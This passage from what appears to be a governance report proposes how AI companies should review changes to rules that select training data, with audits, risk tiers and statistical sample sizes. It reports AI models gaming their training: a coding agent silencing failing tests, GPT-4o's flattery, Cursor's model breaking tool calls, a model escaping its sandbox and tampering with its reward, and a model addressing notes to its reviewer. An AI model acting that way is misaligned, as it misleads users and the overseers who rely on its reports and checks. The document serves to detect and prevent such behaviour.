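A company also has to check whether its reviewers are doing their job. Many large firms use a structure called the three lines of defence. The first line is the staff who take the risk, here the team that writes the selection criterion. The second is specialists who challenge them, such as alignment staff. The third is internal audit, which examines whether the other two lines work and reports to the board of directors. The Federal Reserve and OCC described a similar division in 2011 and added that auditors who help validate models should not assess the validation system.

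An auditor might take the last 20 changes to the selection criterion and check whether the alignment reviewer heard about each one in time, opened any sessions and received a written answer. If the reviewer had approved all 20 within five minutes, the auditor should tell the board. The auditor would not decide whether the shipping session belonged in the training set.

Jonas Schuett, a researcher in AI governance, proposed this structure for AI companies in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023). In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2024), he argued that auditors could find ineffective practices, give the board a more accurate picture of risk and serve as a contact for whistleblowers. He also noted that audit adds friction, that senior managers can capture it, and that its value depends on whether auditors can recognise bad practices.

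*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, reports a survey of 92 specialists from AI companies, universities and civil society about 50 proposed practices, including an internal audit team and a board committee on risk. The 51 who replied agreed, on average, with every practice. Such broad agreement doesn't help much in choosing which practices a company should adopt first, and nobody had tested any of them on training data.

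Since then, adoption has mostly been at the top of companies, through bodies such as OpenAI's board committee and those promised in the voluntary White House accord. A board committee is too far from the work to notice by itself that a filter favours sessions with silenced tests, but it could be useful if it received the list of overridden objections every quarter.

### Objections to sign-offs and vetoes

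Approvals can turn into rubber stamps, as happened at NASA. Foam came off during Columbia's last flight, as it had on an earlier mission, after which a review accepted a justification for continuing to fly. The chair of Columbia's mission management team later admitted in an email that this justification was "lousy".

The Federal Reserve and OCC suggested judging validators' influence by actual cases in which a bank changed a model because of them. A company could likewise check a reviewer's record of refusals for signs of rubber-stamping, but a reviewer who has never refused a proposal may have received only good ones. To find out, the company could occasionally slip in a criterion that it knows would reward silenced tests. A reviewer who normally catches 80% of such proposals would miss three in a row less than 1% of the time. The company would withdraw the planted proposals before training,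 so a miss would do no harm.

Adding more approvers is often a poor remedy. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board warned against blind faith in redundant safeguards, since each one makes the organisation more complex. If five departments have to approve a change, each may assume that another has read the sessions. The Navy's reactor programme instead treats agreement as a reason for care, so when nobody disagrees, its managers have to do the critical examination themselves.

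Delay is a more serious objection. At Cursor's five-hour pace, a two-day sign-off would hold up nine releases if it applied to each of them. Facebook's approval process mainly slowed changes meant to reduce harm, and a company that discovered its agent was silencing tests would not want to wait two days to drop those sessions. Temporary exceptions with an expiry date, like those in the 2011 bank guidance, solve part of this problem, but they can become routine, as NASA's waivers did.

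A strict process may also lead people to make decisions outside it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board listed an informal chain of command, operating outside NASA's rules, among the causes of the accident. Engineers at two NASA centres discussed the foam strike by email, but their messages never reached the managers running the mission. An AI team could avoid a sign-off without breaking a rule, either by describing a new selection criterion as data cleaning or by keeping the old criterion and choosing between finished models by how many users returned.

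No process can completely stop engineers from going around a reviewer, but they have little reason to if the reviewer answers within a day and often approves. Auditors can also compare the filters in the training code with the list of approved changes to find any that skipped review, whatever their authors called them.

People with a veto may be held responsible for the product. If executives blame the alignment researcher whenever a model misbehaves, the researcher will learn to veto anything doubtful. The product team may also stop checking its own work because someone else has approved it.

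The 2011 bank guidance separated two kinds of accountability. A model's owner had ultimate responsibility for how it performed, while the Federal Reserve and OCC wanted banks to pay and judge validators on the quality of their validation. If training data were handled the same way, the owner of the selection criterion would answer for what the model learned, and the reviewer for whether they had read enough sessions and reported what they found. An executive who overrode the reviewer would answer for that decision by name.

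## Matching the level of review to the change

An alignment researcher who has to read sessions before every change to a training rule will soon fall behind and either delay everyone else or stop reading. A company therefore needs a way to decide which changes require an approval that is hard to override and which require only a notice.

Many software companies have tried sending every change for approval to a change advisory board, a committee from outside the team that wrote the code. DORA's *Streamlining change approval*, from a long-running research programme on how companies deliver software, reports that this kind of approval makes delivery worse. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* quotes *Accelerate*, a 2018 book in which Forsgren, Humble and Kim found that outside approval slowed delivery and recovery from failures, had no correlation with how many changes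 failed, and was worse than having no approval process at all.

These are correlations, and companies may add approvals because their systems are fragile. Failed changes in this research are also usually problems like outages, which people notice quickly. The flattering GPT-4o update would have counted as a success on launch day because the software worked. The findings are therefore good evidence about the drawbacks of approvals but weak evidence about their benefits for training data. Forrester's *The New Change Management* found that effective change management was associated with more reliable systems, but sending every change to a board regardless of risk was not. This favours sorting changes by risk.

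The scheme below matches the level of review to the change being made to selection criteria. It is a proposal based on the algebra and cases in earlier sections, and does not describe any company's current practice.

### Four questions about a change

Does acceptance depend on what the model did? If it doesn't, the change alters only the mix of tasks.

A change can add a new signal or give an existing one a new weight, but adding a signal also changes the relative weight of every other signal. If a company gives a new reward 20% of the total, a primary reward that used to make up all of it drops to 80%, even though nobody edited that reward's weight.

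The level of review should depend partly on whether the model acts with tools or advises vulnerable people. Tools matter because they let a bad habit do damage directly, and because training that works for chat may not carry over. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, most of the alignment training for Claude 4 used ordinary chats without tools, which had been enough for models used mainly for chat but was not enough for agents.

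Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a more alarming experiment, in which researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments (practice tasks with their scoring rules) where models had cheated or could cheat. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other organisations' systems and tampered with its own reward. OpenAI already has a similar rule, which requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning that involves tools once a model is at least as capable as its Sol model.

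A company should check a model's logs to find out whether vulnerable people use it, because actual use can differ from intended use. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI wrote that people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had not been a primary focus. A general chatbot almost always has vulnerable users.

One factor in choosing the level of review is how quickly the company can reverse the change, because its effects can last long after the code is deleted. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to a reward for ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality. That personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. The habit also spread to responses that didn't use the personality, and OpenAI found many mentions of goblins in the examples it used for supervised fine-tuning. The company retired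 the personality, removed the reward and filtered the data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so it mentioned goblins too.

A change is fully reversed only when no model in use or in training still carries its effects. Reversal can be quick if someone notices the problem early. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic saw signs of reward hacking in a training run, went back to a copy of the model saved three days earlier, and changed the environments before continuing.

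### A power for each class of change

| Class of change | Example | Power of the independent reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance does not depend on what the model did | Keep only sessions in which the user chose Python | Being informed |
| Acceptance depends on what the model did, but the signal and its weight already have approval | Rewrite the code that detects kept edits so that it runs faster | Review, with two working days to comment |
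| New signal or weight, for a model without tools that vulnerable people rarely use | Reward accepted suggestions in a tool that completes spreadsheet formulas | Sign-off |
| New signal or weight, for a model that acts with tools or advises vulnerable people | Count accepted changes as success for a coding agent | Sign-off that only the chief executive can waive, plus authority to stop a run |

A change moves down one row if the company could not fully reverse it within about a week. For example, permanently deleting every dropped session would need review even if the filter were neutral, because nobody could audit those sessions afterwards. Privacy law may still require the deletion.

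Urgent repairs should not have to wait for approval. A company that finds its agent disabling tests should be able to drop those sessions from training the same day, then get approval within a week. If nobody approves the filter by then, it should lapse. Otherwise, a hasty filter could become permanent, and the model could learn something worse.

The owner of the criterion has a reason to classify a change as needing too little review, since that means less work. The reviewer should therefore be able to move any change down the table to a stricter class, and should check some of the notices in the top row. For example, the owner might submit a rule to drop very long sessions as a notice about computing costs, although the length of a session often depends on what the model did.

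### What a proposal should contain

*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) describes the closest published model, the Reward Report, which is designed for systems that learn from their own use. The developer records what the system optimises, how it could go wrong and who chose the measures. The template includes the question "Is data reweighted, filtered, or discarded?" It also separates performance metrics, which are part of the reward, from oversight metrics, which the company monitors but leaves out of the reward. In the running example, acceptance would be a performance metric and the share of silenced tests would be an oversight metric.

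*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) had presented Reward Reports as documentation to complete in advance. Gilbert and colleagues argue that this is not enough because a system's effects emerge only after people use it, so they add a log of changes and events that should prompt another review. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) extends the idea to systems that don't formally use reinforcement learning, which would include a filter for supervised fine-tuning.

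A Reward Report describes a whole system and gives nobody the power to refuse. For Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3, Gilbert and colleagues do ask who has a veto over its public operation, but by then the model has already learned from its data. A proposal for a single rule can be much shorter. The engineer in the running example might submit this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| The rule in words | Train on every session the user accepted, because acceptance suggests that the work was good |
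| The rule in code | The filter itself, including what it does with damaged logs, crashed tools and users who never react |
| Acceptance rates by behaviour | 80% for silenced tests, 60% for honest reports |
| Samples | Random kept and dropped sessions, plus extra sessions in which a test failed |
| Expected change | Silenced tests rise from 30% to about 36% of sessions with a failing test after one round |
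| Conditions for withdrawal | Stop using the rule if silenced tests rise above 30% on a fixed set of tasks |

The engineer's own prediction already meets the condition for withdrawal, so filling in the form would probably have stopped this proposal before a reviewer saw it. Reviewers need the rule in words to see what the engineer meant and in code to see what will happen.

Someone also has to choose which behaviours to count. The owner and the reviewer should each add some, but neither can list behaviours nobody has thought of. OpenAI first counted uses of the word "goblin" because a safety researcher had noticed a few and asked colleagues to include the word in a check. An audit therefore needs some open-ended reading as well as counts of known behaviours.

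### Auditing the running example

Suppose the reviewer suspects that users accept silenced tests more often than honest reports, and wants to check this on a sample. The usual standard is 80% power at 5% significance. That means the check has an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it is real, and a 5% chance of reporting one if it isn't. For acceptance rates of 80% and 60%, the number of sessions needed of each kind is about

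$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \,(0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.6 \times 0.4)}{(0.8 - 0.6)^2} \approx 78$$

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard values for that significance and power. A slightly more careful formula gives 82, so about 80 of each kind is enough. The sample has to come from the log before filtering, since the kept sessions alone cannot show an acceptance rate. Silenced tests make up 30% of the sessions with a failing test, so the reviewer needs about 270 such sessions to find 80 of them. Software can find these sessions because the log records each test run.

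Smaller gaps are much harder to detect. If users accepted 80% of silenced tests and 75% of honest reports, the reviewer would need about 1,100 sessions of each kind to detect the gap. Ten rounds of selection with that gap would still raise the share of silenced tests from 30% to 45%. A small audit that finds no difference therefore gives little reassurance about a rule the company will apply many times.

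The reviewer also has to compare scores from the same or similar tasks. OpenAI's goblin audit compared scores for different outputs on the same task, and found that the Nerdy reward scored outputs with creature words higher than outputs without them in 76.2% of the datasets. When the score comes from a user's reaction, the reviewer can usually only match sessions by task type and difficulty.

Open-ended reading needs a different calculation. If a behaviour occurs in 1% of kept sessions, the chance that $n$ random sessions contain no case of it is $0.99^n$, so a reviewer needs to read 299 sessions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. At three minutes a session, that takes about 15 hours, which is a reasonable amount of time for a new reward on a coding agent but far too much for a filter on programming languages.

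The figure holds only if the reviewer recognises the behaviour whenever it appears. A reviewer who misses one case in five needs to read about 370 sessions. Rarer behaviours also require more reading, about 830 random sessions for a behaviour present in 0.36% of kept sessions.

### Models that companies retrain every few hours

A company that releases a model every five hours makes about 34 releases a week. Nobody can read 299 sessions for each, and a weekly meeting could come too late. In the running example, silenced tests rise from 30% to 88% over ten rounds, which would take just over two days at that pace. A five-hour update probably changes a model much less than a full round does, but the company would still need to catch drift between meetings.

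It can do this by approving the rule and its limits in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes this approach to medical software that manufacturers keep updating, and its final guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A plan describes the intended modifications, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their likely effects (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). Updates within the plan do not need a new application, but other changes may still require one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

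For a coding agent, the reviewer would approve the rule, its weight, a set of tests and a limit for each test. Every batch that stayed within the limits could go ahead with only an automatic notice. If a version crossed a limit, the company would keep the last good version in service and stop training on new sessions until the reviewer had looked at the problem.

The limits have to allow for chance. Suppose the approved agent silences 10% of tests on a fixed set of 500 tasks. An unchanged agent's score would typically vary by about 1.3 percentage points. With 34 releases a week, a limit that an unchanged agent crosses 5% of the time would produce one or two false alarms a week, and staff would learn to ignore them. A limit of 14% would produce a false alarm only once every few months.

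Each version also has to be compared with the approved version, not just the one before it. If the check that Jackson and colleagues run before each release compared only consecutive versions, a rise of one point per release could pass every time and add up to 34 points in a week.

Several other kinds of drift should also reopen approval:

- The gap in acceptance rates widens, perhaps because users have stopped checking the agent's work.
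- The pipeline drops a growing share of sessions.
- The company changes the agent's tools, the accept button or the group of people who use it.
- A model that scores the sessions becomes less accurate.

*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) describes a scoring model that went out of date. Researchers used one model to predict how well another model's proposals would work, and checked the predictions against real results. A predictor that stayed fixed throughout training was at first about as reliable as one they kept updating, but it became less reliable as the model making the proposals changed. An approved scoring model therefore needs regular checks against people's judgments, even if nobody has changed it.

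Gilbert and colleagues foresaw real-time fine-tuning, and their template includes "update triggers", such as a metric outside a safe range or a group of people with the power to demand an audit. Approval should also expire after a fixed period, perhaps three months, in case the agent has drifted in a way that the limits don't cover.

### The thumbs signal in GPT-4o

OpenAI's thumbs reward was a new signal for a chatbot that many vulnerable people used, so it would belong in the bottom row of the table. The proposal would have needed to compare how often users approved of frank and flattering answers to similar questions. OpenAI has since said that user feedback can favour agreeable responses, so this comparison might have revealed the problem.

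It might also have shown only a small gap, which a reviewer could reasonably have accepted. Each change in the update had looked beneficial on its own, so reviewing one rule at a time could have missed the combined effect. Some changes, such as the one to memory, would never have reached the reviewer because they were not rules for choosing sessions.

The company should therefore treat the combined model as a separate change that needs its own sign-off. It cannot test every combination, since ten changes can combine in 1,024 ways. But it can train one version with all ten changes and ten more that each leave out a different one, possibly using smaller models to save money. If the flattery disappears in the version without the thumbs reward, that reward was necessary for the problem.

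This test can fail to identify a cause. If any two of three changes are enough to produce flattery, removing one still leaves two that produce it. The combined model would still flatter people, but the company would find out only if it measured flattery, and OpenAI had no release test for that. The company should therefore test the combined model for any behaviour that a reviewer raised about a single change. Even then, the scheme would only have improved OpenAI's chances of catching the problem.

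### Cursor's discarded tool calls

Cursor discarded examples with broken tool calls. Whether a call is broken depends on what the model did, so this rule was a way of rewarding a tool-using agent, and introducing it would have required the strongest approval even though it looks like routine cleanup. A reviewer who read the code could have noticed that the model was penalized for failing a task but received no reward or penalty for a broken call.

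An audit of sessions at that point would probably have found only a few ordinary errors, because Composer had not yet learned to break calls deliberately. A limit on the share of discarded examples would have been more useful. Software could count the discarded examples, and a sample of about 2,300 sessions from each version would usually be enough to detect an increase from 1% to 2%.

The scheme fails if the engineer regards the rule as a bug fix and never submits it for review. A company could guard against this by programming its training pipeline to reject any filter without a recorded approval. Anthropic took a similar approach to its training environments in April 2026, when it froze all changes to them for about a month and rebuilt its review process. Rewards now have to conform to an agreed specification, and each repaired environment needed a new certificate before it could enter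 another training run.

Anthropic flagged more than 10% of its environments during the freeze for problems including reward hacking and broken tasks. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes wrongly dismissed automated warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training longer. Dismissing a warning should therefore require a written reason and, for changes in the bottom row of the table, a second reader.

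These were practice environments, not user sessions, but they show why a company should not rely only on tests of the finished model. Anthropic later assessed incidents in which its models broke into real systems, and wrote that its audits before release had not warned it of misalignment that severe.

### A filter written as a prompt

Many companies could use a second model to choose the sessions. Suppose its prompt says "Keep sessions in which the assistant completed the task." The model relies on the agent's reports and accepts 80% of sessions in which the agent silenced a failing test and 60% of honest sessions. An engineer adds "without disabling any checks" to the prompt, and acceptance of sessions with silenced tests falls to 10%. After one round of training, the next agent silences about 7% of failing tests, instead of 36% under the original prompt. This four-word edit changes the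 reward more than most new signals would, but the engineer may think of it as tidying up a prompt.

This problem has already come up in content moderation. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) describes how policy experts used to write a platform's rules and machine-learning teams then implemented them. When a language model applies the rules, the prompt becomes the policy, so the two groups have to work more closely. By the same reasoning, editing a prompt that selects training sessions should count as a new weight.

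Reading the prompt is not enough to approve it. In *Prompt Governance?*, Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026) reviewed 287 papers on the standing instructions that developers give to language models. They found conflicting claims about how reliably such instructions work, and warned that governing the text can create a "false sense of control". *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) similarly concludes that moderation prompts need robust evaluations and other safeguards.

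Experiments by Williams and colleagues show how much the details matter. They tested four versions of a model that filtered out harmful conversations. The first had a general instruction, the second a list of principles, and the third a five-point scale with a cut-off at two. The fourth used the general instruction but trained against the rejected conversations instead of discarding them. All four seemed sensible, but none was clearly best across the settings.

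The reviewer should therefore approve the prompt, the model that reads it and the cut-off together. The company can keep a fixed set of sessions that people have already judged, including at least 80 silenced tests and 80 honest reports, and run every new version of the filter on it. The company would also need to do this when it upgrades the filtering model, because a new model may make different decisions with the same prompt.

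The agent may also learn to influence the filter directly. During the run that Anthropic rolled back, the model began writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer. It also added excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. A person reading the kept sessions should look for text that seems addressed to the filter rather than the user.
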